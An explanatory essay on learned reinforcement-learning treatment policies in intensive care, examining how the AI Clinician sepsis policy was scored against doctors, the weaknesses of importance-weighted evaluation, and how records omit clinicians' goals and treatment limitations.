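# Learned treatment policies and the unrecorded goals of clinicians

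## What is a learned treatment policy, and which goal is it judged on?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm searches for a rule for making a series of decisions and scores each candidate rule by its total numerical reward. A learned policy is a rule that the algorithm derives from the hospital records of past patients. It gives a treatment, or a probability for each treatment, for every condition a patient may be in. Researchers then estimate whether patients would have fared better under the policy than they did under the clinicians who treated them.

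Much of this work concerns intensive care. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 such studies from 2010 to 2019, 16 of them on drug dosing. The approach appeals partly because other evidence is scarce. Only 9% of treatment recommendations in intensive care rest on randomised trials, and many patients may be too ill to enter one.

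Whether a learned policy is better than the doctors depends on the reward, which the researcher chooses as the measure of success. The doctors had their own aims, which the records seldom contain.

### One patient, described for an algorithm

A hypothetical patient, a woman of 70, is in intensive care with sepsis, a condition in which the body reacts so strongly to an infection that its organs begin to fail. Her blood pressure is low. Every four hours, her doctor decides how much intravenous fluid to give her and how much vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels.

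Her *state* is the algorithm's description of her at each of these moments, including her age, other illnesses, blood pressure and latest laboratory values. An *action* is one combination of doses. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes sepsis studies that sort each of the two treatments into five dose bands, which makes 25 possible actions. After an action, she moves to a new state, better or worse, with some probability. Liu and colleagues compare these transition probabilities to a prognosis. The standard mathematical model, a Markov decision process, assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include anything in her history that still matters.

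A treatment *policy* specifies a dose, or a probability for each dose, in every state. It is like a clinical protocol but can use far more detail about the individual patient.

The *reward* is a number that the researcher attaches to outcomes or states. A simple choice for sepsis, used in the AI Clinician of 2018, is +100 for a patient who is alive after 90 days and −100 for one who is not. Later rewards usually count for less, because the researcher multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a death 20 steps from now (a little over three days) counts as −82. With γ = 0.9, it counts as −12. Choosing γ may look like a technical decision, but it involves a judgment about how much a late death matters compared with an early one.

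The *return* is the discounted sum of rewards over one patient's course. The *value* of a policy is the average return expected if doctors follow it. Suppose 70% of patients in this woman's state would survive under some policy. Ignoring discounting, the policy's value in that state is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40.

Many algorithms find a good policy by estimating action values. The action value of a dose in a given state is the expected return from giving that dose now and acting optimally from then on. It equals the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the states that may follow. Because each estimate depends on the estimates for later states, a death on day nine can lower the estimate for a dose on day two. The learned policy picks the dose with the highest action value in each state.

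Anything the reward leaves out has no influence on that choice. A reward for survival alone, for example, leaves out disability and length of stay. Rewarding something easier to measure can be worse. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) warn in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that rewarding only blood pressure targets may lead to excessive doses of vasopressor and long-term harm.

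### Learning from stored records

An algorithm that learns a board game can play it millions of times and try random moves to find out what follows. The equivalent on a ward would be to occasionally give patients a random dose of vasopressor and observe whether they survive. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) gives the danger of such exploration as the reason most reinforcement learning work in healthcare is offline, meaning that it uses only stored data. Riachi and colleagues also call it infeasible or even unethical to evaluate a policy on patients.

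The drawback is that the algorithm can learn only from doses that doctors chose to give. Where doctors rarely gave a dose to patients in a given state, the algorithm must extrapolate that dose's action value. Because it picks the dose with the highest estimated value, it tends to pick doses whose extrapolated values are too high.

Riachi and colleagues describe a sepsis policy, learned by Raghu and colleagues in 2017, that gave *less* aggressive treatment to the most severely ill patients. This is probably because the records included many very sick patients who received aggressive treatment and scored badly, since the reward penalised organ failure, but no comparable patients whom doctors had left untreated. Such data could not show that withholding treatment is worse. Newer algorithms discourage actions that the data barely cover. Zhao accepts that this reduces extrapolation, but it can't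 recover a treatment effect that the data never identified.

### Estimating the value of a policy nobody followed

Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of one policy from data that a different policy produced. A standard method is importance weighting, which gives a past patient more weight if the learned policy would have been more likely than her doctors to give the treatment she received, and less weight if it would have been less likely.

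The researcher first fits a behaviour policy, a statistical model of observed practice that gives the probability of each dose in each state. For every decision in a patient's course there is then a ratio, L/B, where L is the probability that the learned policy gives to the dose she received and B is the probability under the behaviour policy. Her weight ρ is the product of these ratios over her k decisions:

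ρ = (L₁ / B₁) × (L₂ / B₂) × … × (Lₖ / Bₖ)

With n patients, whose returns are G₁ to Gₙ, the estimated value of the learned policy is the weighted average of the returns:

value = (ρ₁G₁ + ρ₂G₂ + … + ρₙGₙ) / (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₙ)

In an invented example with three patients, one survived and two died. The learned policy gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 to the three doses the survivor received, and the behaviour policy gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25. Each ratio is 2, so her weight is their product, 8. The patients who died have weights of 1.5 and 0.5. With returns of +100 for survival and −100 for death, the estimate is (800 − 150 − 50) / 10 = 60, which corresponds to 80% survival. The learned policy appears much better than the care the patients received, under which one in three survived, but 80% of the weight comes from a single patient.

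Dividing by the number of patients instead of the sum of the weights gives an estimator that is unbiased in theory. Here it would give 200, even though the best possible return is 100. The weighted average stays within the range of possible returns but has some bias.

The effective sample size is the number of patients such an estimate really rests on. A common formula, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, gives 1.5 for the three patients above. The problem is larger in real studies, because each further decision multiplies the weight by another ratio. Gottesman and colleagues report a sepsis policy for which a cohort of 3,855 patients shrank to an effective sample of a few dozen. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, had 44,894 Korean stroke patients with only two decisions each, and still found an effective sample size of 0.21%. Rhee therefore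 ruled out importance weighting and fitted a model of each policy's value directly. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* (2026) still uses the weights, with a transformation that keeps the long products from growing too large.

A larger sample wouldn't fix every problem, because the weights correct for differences in dosing only if the state includes the information doctors used to choose doses. Gottesman and colleagues give the example of severely ill patients, who receive fluids earlier and still have worse outcomes. Early fluids therefore look harmful unless the analysis adjusts for how sick the patients were.

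Rhee finds a related error in the reward itself. Disability three months after a stroke depends heavily on how severe the stroke was, so a reward based on it partly measures severity. Under one version of the reward, the learned policy scored 0.0101 higher than the physicians (p = 0.0002). When Rhee subtracted the part of each outcome that a model could predict from the patient's initial condition, the lead fell to 0.0025, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The subtraction may also remove some real treatment effect, and Rhee offers it as a stress test, not an estimate of benefit. Still, a lead that shrinks this much after the adjustment is weak evidence that the policy is better than the physicians.

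### What the records hold

Researchers in this field often use MIMIC, a set of hospital records. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (2023) describes a version that covers 73,181 stays in intensive care. According to *Research Topics and Trends in MIMIC‐IV* (2026), it includes vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses, procedures, medications and free-text notes. It also records deaths, which occurred in hospital in 11.6% of the intensive-care stays and within a year in 38.6%. A reward for leaving hospital alive would therefore count 27% of the stays as successes even though the patient died within a year.

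Such data usually lack the aim of treatment. A table can show that a patient received a certain dose of vasopressor at 2 a.m. without showing whether the doctor expected her to recover or was keeping her alive until her son arrived. Even the medical reason for a drug is often missing. Feather, Appelbaum and colleagues (2023) note in *Indication documentation and indication-based prescribing within electronic prescribing systems* that hospital staff don't routinely document it on inpatient orders, although this is recommended.

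Some goals appear in free-text notes, but someone has to extract them. In *Classification of Documented Goals of Care Among Hospitalized Patients* (2024), two physicians read the notes of 109 patients at high risk of death and classified the goal of each documented discussion as comfort, function, longer life, or unclear. They found discussions for 85 of the patients and agreed on the category 75% of the time. An algorithm that receives only doses and laboratory values lacks this information.

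### Why a doctor and a learned policy may disagree

If the learned policy's dose differs from the doctor's, the policy may be wrong, for any of the reasons above. But even if the policy is right by its own reward, that doesn't necessarily mean the doctor made a mistake.

The doctor may have had a different goal. Riachi and colleagues suggest that clinicians who treat early may favour prevention, and that those who order more tests may be more averse to risk. (Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed decisions, is an attempt to recover such preferences.)

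Another possibility is that the doctor knew something that isn't in the data. A doctor at the bedside sees how a patient breathes and hears what the family says, and little of this is recorded as numbers. Cutler, Skinner and colleagues (2019) point out in *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences* that even detailed clinical data reveal only part of what a physician knows about a patient's health.

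Two doctors with the same goal and the same information can also hold different beliefs about what a treatment does. Cutler and colleagues gave American physicians written cases and found very different views on how to treat the same patient. They associate as much as 35% of end-of-life spending in Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, with physicians' beliefs unsupported by clinical evidence. This estimate is rough because they could not link doctors to their own patients and instead matched survey answers to spending by region. An unusual belief can also be correct. Where so few recommendations rest on trials, the doctor's estimate of a drug's effect may be better than the one an algorithm draws from confounded records.

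Finally, the doctor may have made an error, such as misreading a result or forgetting a drug, and so chosen badly by the doctor's own goal, information and beliefs. The economist Ashesh Rambachan draws the line between belief and error differently, counting systematically inaccurate beliefs as mistakes too. But Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, also cautions that a choice can differ from a model's without being a mistake, because the decision-maker has other preferences or private information.

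### A worked example: the drug with side effects

The following numbers are invented. A drug raises survival from 65% to 70%, and it raises the rate of severe side effects from 10% to 30%. Let a doctor put weight w on survival and 1 − w on avoiding severe side effects. The sum of the two is a composite outcome, a single score that combines several outcomes with weights. Treatment adds 0.05w through survival and costs 0.20(1 − w) through side effects, so it is right only if

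0.05w > 0.20(1 − w), that is, if w > 0.8.

Treating 100 patients with the drug saves five lives and causes 20 severe side effects. The drug is worth giving to someone who thinks a death is more than four times as bad as a severe side effect. How easily that threshold is met depends a good deal on the side effect.

| Weight on survival (w) | Score with the drug | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
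| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.675 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.775 |

A doctor who withholds the drug loses 5 points when judged on survival alone (the top row), but is right at any weight w below 0.8. The side effects are then an omitted payoff, which is something the decision-maker cared about that is missing from the score. Adding them to the score would not solve the problem, because somebody would still have to choose w, and Zhao observes that the weights in composite rewards embed judgments about severity and trade-offs.

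Four doctors might all withhold the drug for different reasons. One has a weight of 0.5 and is acting on a different goal. The other three have a weight of 0.9, at which the drug is worth giving to the average patient. One of these three knows that this patient has a kidney problem, which is missing from the data and puts the risk of severe side effects with the drug at 60%. At that risk, withholding is correct. Another believes that the drug adds one point of survival instead of five, and withholding would also be correct if that were true. The third meant to prescribe the drug but forgot.

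All four leave the same entry in the records, and an evaluation on survival counts the same 5 points against each. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) considers a similar set of cases, in which human decisions and a model of recorded outcomes diverge because of poor decisions, unobserved information, or a gap between the recorded outcome and what the experts were predicting. It concludes that observational data alone cannot distinguish these cases.

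## How did a learned sepsis policy come to score above doctors?

The AI Clinician, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018, is a learned policy for giving fluids and vasopressors in sepsis. Its developers, doctors and engineers mainly at Imperial College London, reported that it scored well above the doctors in the records. Imperial claimed in a press release, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, that the system matched or beat the doctors' decisions 98% of the time. No doctor had yet treated a patient on its advice, so "beat" could only mean a higher estimated value under the reward that the developers had chosen.

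Other researchers soon built on the work, and by March 2019 well over a dozen preprints had used the same sepsis data, according to *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). That paper, the developers' reply to their critics, explains several choices that the original left implicit.

### From hospital records to a policy

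The developers took 17,083 admissions with sepsis from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of MIMIC that covers one Boston teaching hospital from 2001 to 2012. They used 80% of these to learn policies and the other 20% to choose between them. For the final test they used 79,073 admissions from eRI, a much larger American database owned by Philips. They dropped 331 of its 459 intensive care units because their dose records were too sparse.

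The data for each patient covered 48 variables, such as age, vital signs and laboratory values, in four-hour steps over up to 72 hours. A clustering algorithm sorted the four-hour records into 750 groups by similarity of the patient's condition. These groups became the states, along with two more for discharge and death. The actions were the 25 dose combinations described earlier.

The developers estimated the transition probabilities by counting how often patients in one state who received a given combination moved to each other state. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the policy would choose only among treatments that doctors gave fairly often. The reward was the ±100 for survival at 90 days described earlier, with a discount factor of 0.99.

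The algorithm, called policy iteration, starts with a random policy and calculates the value of every action under it. It then switches each state to the action with the highest value, recalculates, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

The developers repeated this process 500 times with different samples and clusterings to produce 500 candidate policies. They scored each one by weighted importance sampling, the weighted average described earlier. Because a learned policy recommends only one combination in each state, any patient who ever received a different one would have had a weight of zero. The developers therefore softened the policies for scoring, giving the recommended combination a probability of 99% and the other 24 a total of 1%. They picked the candidate whose score had the highest lower confidence bound and tested it on eRI.

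### 84.5 against 56.9

In eRI, the chosen policy had a median value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. The policy gave less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors did. Patients in eRI received vasopressors 17% of the time and would have received them 30% of the time under the policy. Later policies differ from doctors in a similar way. In *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, doctors gave neither fluid nor vasopressors about 25% of the time, and all the learned policies did this less often.

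The two values can be roughly converted into death rates. The average course in MIMIC-III lasted about 14 steps, and over 14 steps the discount shrinks the +100 for survival to about +87. If courses in eRI were similar, the doctors' 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of about 17%, close to the 16.4% of these patients who died in hospital. The policy's 84.5 corresponds to a mortality below 2%. Taken literally, the result means that better doses of two familiar treatments would prevent around nine in ten of the deaths. The developers never claimed this. In IEEE Spectrum's *“AI Clinician” Makes Treatment Plans for Patients With Sepsis*, one of them, Anthony Gordon, spoke of changing mortality by a few percentage points. Because the estimate is so far above what the developers hoped for, it probably reflects the scoring method more than the doses.

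Selection could be part of the problem, because the best of 500 estimated scores is likely to be too high by chance. Testing the policy in a second database guards against this, but it can't correct a fault in the scoring method, since both tests used the same one. The choice of behaviour policy also mattered. When the developers held the learned policy fixed and varied the behaviour policy 500 times, the learned policy's lower confidence bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound in 66.4% of the runs.

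In a more direct comparison, the developers also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to the policy's, and rose as the doses moved away in either direction. But a patient who received far more fluid than the policy recommended may have been sicker to begin with. The analysis also averages doses over each patient's stay, and Komorowski and colleagues point out that a patient who received a litre too much and later a litre too little counts as a perfect match. Even so, this kind of evidence has remained popular. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports a later model for vasopressin, a vasopressor, with the same main finding that mortality was lower where care matched the algorithm.

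### Why survival?

The developers assumed that clinicians make decisions to maximise the patient's chance of a good outcome. They defined a good outcome as survival, and deliberately excluded normal blood pressure and all other targets for the first hours of treatment.

The medical evidence is the strongest part of Komorowski and colleagues' case for this. They note that trials comparing blood pressure targets in sepsis have found no difference in mortality. Improving short-term measures such as urine output or oxygen levels can even worsen long-term survival. They add that doctors often balance the short and long term badly, for example by giving too much fluid to raise blood pressure, and that senior doctors have to warn junior ones against "making the numbers look good".

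This is a good argument against rewarding blood pressure, but it doesn't establish what the doctors in the records were trying to achieve. Survival is a fair measure of a doctor who gives fluid to raise a patient's blood pressure because he believes it will save her, and the comparison may expose a false belief, but it is an unfair measure of a doctor who is trying to keep a dying patient awake for her family. Komorowski and colleagues chose 90-day survival because it "is what matters to patients", for which they cite no evidence. Survival surely matters to most patients, but that doesn't make it the only thing that matters to all of them.

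For the final test, the developers used survival to hospital discharge because eRI does not contain 90-day survival. This measure misses deaths after discharge. In their MIMIC-III patients, 11.3% died in hospital and 18.9% within 90 days, so about two in five of the deaths within 90 days came after discharge.

### Using death to infer the goal

The developers did recognise one situation in which doctors are not trying to prolong life. They excluded patients whose treatment had been withdrawn, on the grounds that decisions for these patients no longer aimed at survival and would have led to spurious recommendations. They did not look for a documented decision to withdraw treatment. Instead they inferred one if the patient

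- died within 24 hours of the end of the data collection period,
- had received a vasopressor at some point, and
- was no longer receiving one at the end.

Suppose the hypothetical woman of 70 had agreed with her doctor on admission to have fluids and antibiotics but no vasopressors, and died on the second day. Because she never received a vasopressor, the rule keeps her in the data, where she appears as a very ill patient with low blood pressure, no vasopressor and a return close to −100. The algorithm treats this as a failed attempt to save her, and as evidence that withholding vasopressors is dangerous.

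The rule cannot detect a treatment limitation in patients who never had a vasopressor, and only 35.3% of the MIMIC-III admissions and 30.2% of those in eRI involved one during the 72 hours. It also misses patients whose doctors turned off the ventilator but left the vasopressor running, and patients whose treatment was withdrawn after those 72 hours. If doctors withdraw treatment on day six and the patient dies on day seven, the penalty for the death still applies to the doses given on day two.

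Missed limitations of this kind would push a learned policy towards more vasopressor, and the AI Clinician did recommend more than the doctors gave. A later sepsis policy shows the pattern more plainly. In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) found that their policy consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death. Doctors gave these patients vasopressors only about 40% of the time, and much less often in the last ten hours. The gap persisted when the researchers changed the learning algorithm and when they required several versions of the model to agree, so it did not depend on one method. They don't conclude that the doctors were wrong. Their reward depended only on the patient's final state, and the data did not show when a family had decided, after talking to the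 doctor, to stop extraordinary measures.

It is not known whether missed limitations explain much of the AI Clinician's preference for vasopressors. A competing explanation is that doctors start these drugs too late. Komorowski and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which earlier vasopressor treatment improved the control of shock.

The rule's second problem is that it classifies the doctor's goal by the outcome. In an invented group of 100 patients, all are off vasopressors at the end of the data collection period. For 80 of them, the doctors stopped the drug because blood pressure had recovered, and 4 of these patients die unexpectedly within 24 hours. For the other 20, the doctors had decided to let them die. Of these, 18 die within 24 hours and 2 live a day longer.

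The rule excludes the 22 patients who died within 24 hours, so stopping the drug appears to carry no risk of death in the first day for the 78 who remain. The true risk for patients whom the doctors were trying to save was 4 in 80, or 5%. With no exclusions, the risk would have appeared to be 22%.

In some of the 4 unexpected deaths, a doctor may have stopped the drug too early. A learned policy ought to help doctors avoid that mistake, but the rule removes these deaths from the data and from the doctors' score. It keeps the 2 patients who lived a day longer, although their doctors had made the same decision as for the 18. The doctor knows the goal when stopping the drug, but the rule can only assign one afterwards, based on how long the patient lived.

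Missed limitations make withholding vasopressors look more dangerous than it is, while the exclusions make stopping them look safer than it is. Without knowing the doctors' goals, one can't tell which effect is larger.

### The policy that gave no drugs

In February 2019, Jeter, Josef and colleagues published a critique, *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It drew attention to a figure in the original paper that compared four policies across the 500 models: the doctors', the learned one, a random one, and one that never gave fluids or vasopressors. In most of the models, the last policy scored higher than the doctors'. If these scores were accurate, septic patients would do better without either treatment. Jeter and colleagues wrote that this "does not pass the smell test".

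Komorowski and colleagues, who developed the learned policy, conclude that nobody should compare the no-drug policy's score with the other scores. They explain that the scoring method discards every patient who received either drug, because that treatment doesn't match the no-drug policy. This leaves only the healthiest patients, most of whom survive.

The same mechanism can inflate the score of a policy that treats some patients. In another invented example, 80 of 100 patients are mildly ill and 5% of them die, while 20 are critically ill and half of them die. Without discounting, the doctors' value is 72. A learned policy matches the doctors' treatment of the mildly ill but withholds treatment from the critically ill, whom the doctors always treat. The estimate then gives the critically ill almost no weight, so the policy scores 90, the value for the mildly ill alone. It would score 90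 even if withholding treatment killed all 20 critically ill patients, which would make its true value 52.

Jeter and colleagues argue that something like this happened with the AI Clinician. When patients die despite the best available care, their deaths count in full against the doctors but barely count against a policy that would have treated them differently. A policy can therefore score well by departing from the doctors' decisions in the hard cases.

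The details of the scoring make this plausible. If the softened policy spreads its 1% evenly, a dose combination that differs from the recommendation has a probability of about 0.0004 instead of 0.99. If doctors were equally likely to choose either one, a single mismatch would make a patient's weight more than 2,000 times smaller than a match would. If a doctor had an even chance of choosing the policy's combination at each of 14 steps, only about one course in 16,000 would match throughout, and the MIMIC-III validation set had 3,417 patients. Long matches are much more likely in patients whose treatment is simple and hardly changes.

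Komorowski and colleagues reply that the AI Clinician is nothing like the no-drug policy. They argue that if a bias towards untreated, healthy patients explained its results, it would mostly recommend no drugs, but it recommends more vasopressor than the doctors gave. They also report that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended combination more than 5% of the time.

This reply does not fully answer the objection. The policy's recommendations came from the transition probabilities, and the developers used the importance weights only afterwards, to choose among the 500 candidates and score the winner. The recommendations are therefore poor evidence about whether the policy's *score* depends on easy patients. (This also weakens the critics' claim that the policy learned to avoid treating the very sick because of the weighting. The weighting could favour such a policy among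 the candidates, but did not create it.) A combination that doctors choose 5% of the time is common enough to estimate its immediate effects, but far too rare to follow many patients through a whole course of it. Checking which patients received the most weight would settle the matter, but the reply doesn't report this.

Jeter and colleagues had also asked for evidence that the transition probabilities fit the data. In response, the developers simulated 2.5 million courses of treatment under the doctors' own policy and obtained a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. But a model built by counting transitions will reproduce their average outcome almost automatically. It could still be badly wrong about what happens when patients get different doses, which is what the AI Clinician was built to predict.

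### Fifteen hours of low blood pressure

Jeter and colleagues also tried to reproduce the system. They had asked for the code in October 2018 and had not received it when they did the work, so they followed the published description. They used 5,366 patients from MIMIC-III, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors, and one-hour steps in place of four. These were sicker patients, with a mortality of 40%. The best learned policy again outscored the doctors, with a value of 40 against roughly 15 to 20. (This cohort could not have tested the no-drug result, since it contained nobody who had gone without drugs.)

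Jeter and colleagues then plotted the policy's recommendations for one patient. For much of the time between hours 20 and 35, the patient's mean arterial pressure was below the recommended minimum of 65 mmHg, and the policy recommended no treatment. They blame the reward, at least partly. Doctors balance short-term aims, such as adequate blood pressure, against long-term ones, but an algorithm rewarded only at the end may never learn how vasopressors relate to blood pressure. It might also give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure, which Jeter and colleagues consider harmful.

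Two objections are mixed together here, one to the algorithm's goal and one to its estimation. If doctors rightly want an adequate blood pressure for its own sake, the reward is wrong, and no amount of data would fix it. But if low blood pressure matters because it damages organs and kills people, a reward for survival already covers it, and the objection is that the algorithm failed to detect the damage. The original's four-hour steps are also an estimation problem. Within four hours, a patient's pressure can collapse, a doctor can give a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover. The averaged record may then show a patient with normal pressure who received a vasopressor and did well.

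The developers' argument from the trials seems to medically informed readers like a reasonable answer to the question about the goal, at least for patients whom everyone is trying to save. The developers concede that their estimation uses coarse four-hour steps and that this first model may have learned some incorrect decisions.

Komorowski and colleagues object strongly to the single-patient example, though, because the plot came from a different model trained on different patients, and one case proves little. They also note that the doctors barely increased the vasopressor for more than ten hours while the patient's blood pressure was around 50 mmHg. They call this very unusual, suspect that external factors explain it, and suggest that the patient perhaps should not have been in the training data.

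A decision to limit treatment is one possible explanation, though the plot can't confirm it. If the doctors had made that decision, they weren't trying to correct this patient's blood pressure or prolong survival, and the two sides were arguing about which of those goals to judge a policy on.

Elsewhere, Jeter and colleagues relied too heavily on observed practice. They inferred that the nearly two-thirds of patients in the original study who never received a vasopressor had no need of the AI Clinician. Komorowski and colleagues reply that this treats the doctors' decisions as the gold standard, when the study was meant to find out whether more patients should get a low dose. They are right, because the fact that doctors withheld a drug doesn't show that withholding it was best.

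### Testing the system on new patients

Komorowski and colleagues described the AI Clinician as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and called for prospective testing. Some later descriptions have been less careful. In a 2024 conference paper, Micocci and co-authors state that past studies have demonstrated that the system outperforms human clinicians on average, citing the 2018 AI Clinician paper.

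The developers planned to test the policy, first in "shadow mode", in which it makes recommendations that the treating doctors never see. In 2018 they told IEEE Spectrum that they would check whether patients fared better when their doctors happened to choose the same treatment as the policy. That comparison would have had the same problem as before, since patients whose doctors agree with the policy may be less ill.

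The study they registered measures something more modest, whether doctors find the policy's doses acceptable. The UK Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a test in two National Health Service trusts, first in shadow mode and then with the recommendations shown to clinicians. According to the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2022), senior doctors state the doses they would give before and after seeing the system's suggestion, and rate the suggestion on a scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". This can catch dangerous advice, but it can't show that the policy is better than the doctors, because the doctors' judgement is now the standard.

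A second study would run the system at the bedside in four intensive care units. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* lists an entry requirement that patients be "for full escalation", with no ceiling on their care such as a decision against vasopressors. The first study has a similar exclusion. Someone therefore has to establish the goal of treatment before the patient enters the study, when nobody knows whether she will live. The woman who had declined vasopressors would be excluded. This is a clear improvement on inferring the goal from a death, although the goal can still change after a patient enters, and the requirement doesn't fix the records from which the policy was learned.

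The developers have also changed the system, for instance by penalizing unsafe doses, and have studied how doctors respond to its advice. HospiMedica's *AI-Based System to Recommend Clinical Treatments for Sepsis Patients in ICU* describes an experiment in which 24 clinicians used a simplified version on four simulated cases. Most accepted some parts of a recommendation and rejected others.

None of this has yet produced evidence that patients do better. The first study was due to finish in August 2024, but its registry entry, last updated in October 2023, gives its status as unknown. The second was due to finish in June 2023. AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of the registry entry retrieved in June 2026, also gives its status as unknown, with no update since February 2023. Neither entry lists results. The second study was meant to prepare for a large randomised trial, which would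 be the first to compare patients' outcomes with and without the system's advice.

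## What were clinicians trying to achieve, and how much of it is recorded?

Doctors usually admit patients to intensive care hoping to save them, so survival is a sensible first guess at the goal, and most care plans are consistent with it. In *Treatment Limitation and Risk-Adjusted Mortality Benchmarking in 190 Intensive Care Units*, Nyambod, Wagoh and colleagues (2026) examined 136,236 admissions from 2014 and 2015 in eICU, a public database of American intensive care records. For 86% of them, the care plan entry in the first 24 hours was "full therapy", meaning no limit on life-sustaining treatment.

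A recorded order for full treatment does not reliably show that the patient chose it, because patients also get full treatment when nobody has asked them what they want. Chavez, Richman and colleagues (2018) note in *Reversals and limitations on high-intensity, life-sustaining treatments* that "full code", the equivalent order at Stanford's hospital, may reflect a deliberate choice or a default that nobody discussed.

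### Goals besides survival

A doctor who wants the hypothetical woman of 70 to survive still has to decide what to do in the next four hours, and will often aim for a number. In sepsis this is typically a mean arterial pressure of at least 65 mmHg, the recommended minimum that Jeter and colleagues used to judge the AI Clinician. The AI Clinician's developers say that senior doctors warn juniors against pursuing such numbers for their own sake, so some doctors probably do. The records contain the pressures and the doses, but not necessarily the target. A doctor who raises the dose at 60 mmHg and lowers it at 75 may care about the number itself or about protecting the kidneys.

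Doctors also hold treatment back, sometimes to spare the patient harm. For *End-of-life practices in 11 German intensive care units* (Denke, Jaschinski and colleagues, 2022), senior doctors filled in a form for every patient who died or whose treatment they limited. When doctors first limited treatment, they ruled out dialysis or similar kidney support for 58% of the patients with available data, and vasopressors for 27%. But these figures don't show whether the doctors feared the treatment would do harm, expected it to do no good, or were following a patient's refusal.

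The evidence that doctors care about function after discharge is also indirect. *Predictors and outcomes of withholding and withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* (Fong, Kueh and colleagues, 2024) covered 9,723 admissions in Singapore. Patients who had depended on others for all daily activities had 1.9 times the odds of having treatment withheld, after adjustment for age and severity of illness. In *Limitation of life-sustaining therapies in critically ill patients with COVID-19* (Giabicani, Le Terrier and colleagues, 2023), frail patients had three times the odds of a limitation. The doctors may have been thinking about the life a survivor would return to. They may also have thought that frail patients were more likely to die, which would be a belief about survival and not a separate goal. The German doctors gave poor quality of life as the main reason for only 4% of limitations.

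### Orders that limit treatment

Comfort and the patient's wishes are easier to trace, at least when they lead clinicians to limit treatment. If a patient's heart stops, staff need to know immediately whether to attempt resuscitation, so hospitals tend to record this decision in a separate field. Staff normally make this entry before the outcome, whereas the AI Clinician's rule inferred a withdrawal of treatment partly from the patient's death.

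Nyambod and colleagues found a treatment limitation within 24 hours in 13,496 admissions, or 9.9%. They compared deaths in hospital with the number predicted by APACHE IVa, a severity score that uses the patient's age, illnesses, diagnosis and first-day measurements but not treatment limitations. The last column below is calculated from their counts, using an undiscounted reward of +100 for leaving hospital alive and −100 for dying there.

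| Most restrictive order in the first 24 hours | Admissions | Died in hospital | Observed-to-expected deaths | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full therapy | 117,377 | 6.5% | 0.62 | 87.0 |
| Limits on resuscitation | 11,929 | 26.1% | 1.17 | 47.8 |
| Other treatments limited | 689 | 31.9% | 1.22 | 36.1 |
| Comfort measures only | 878 | 74.1% | 1.87 | −48.3 |
| No entry | 5,363 | 8.8% | 0.78 | 82.5 |
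| All admissions | 136,236 | 8.9% | 0.75 | 82.3 |

The score predicted too many deaths overall, so the baseline ratio of observed to predicted deaths is 0.75, not 1. The ratio was lower for patients under full therapy and higher for patients with any kind of treatment limitation.

These orders imply different goals. Only an order for comfort measures clearly means that clinicians have stopped trying to prolong life. Survival usually remains the aim after an order not to resuscitate, and about three quarters of the patients with limits on resuscitation left hospital alive. In *Death in hospital following ICU discharge*, 61% of patients with acute respiratory failure who had a limitation and left intensive care alive also survived their hospital stay.

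For a learned policy, comfort care changes the reward, while an order against vasopressors removes some of the available actions. The 70-year-old woman who accepts fluids and antibiotics but declines vasopressors wants to live, and her doctor wants that too. If a policy recommends vasopressors for her, its reward matches the doctor's goal, but the doctor isn't allowed to give them.

### Do other studies agree?

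The eICU study is retrospective, and its data are more than ten years old. Larger studies have had similar results. *Variability Among US Intensive Care Units in Managing the Care of Patients* (Hart, Harhay and colleagues, 2015) covered 277,693 patients in 141 American units from 2001 to 2008. Of these patients, 4.8% already had a treatment limitation when they arrived, according to a summary from the lead author's university (Penn Today, *Odds of Reversing ICU Patients' Prior Preferences to Forgo Life-Sustaining Therapies Vary*). This is about half the eICU figure, but it leaves out limitations that doctors added during the first day.

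Switzerland has the best data, because every accredited unit must report to a national registry. Kaufmann, Perren and colleagues (2020), in *Severity-adjusted ICU mortality only tells half the truth*, found a treatment limitation in 13.3% of 157,625 patients from 2016 and 2017. Amacher, Gebert and colleagues (2026), in *Timing matters*, used the same registry up to 2024, so the two studies overlap. Of 654,660 stays, 10% had a limitation at admission and another 6% had one added later.

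The proportions in the Swiss registry are much higher for sepsis. Of 31,498 stays with sepsis or septic shock, 17% had a treatment limitation at admission and another 14% acquired one later. So in nearly a third of stays for the condition that most learned policies address, doctors could not use every treatment or were not always trying to prolong life.

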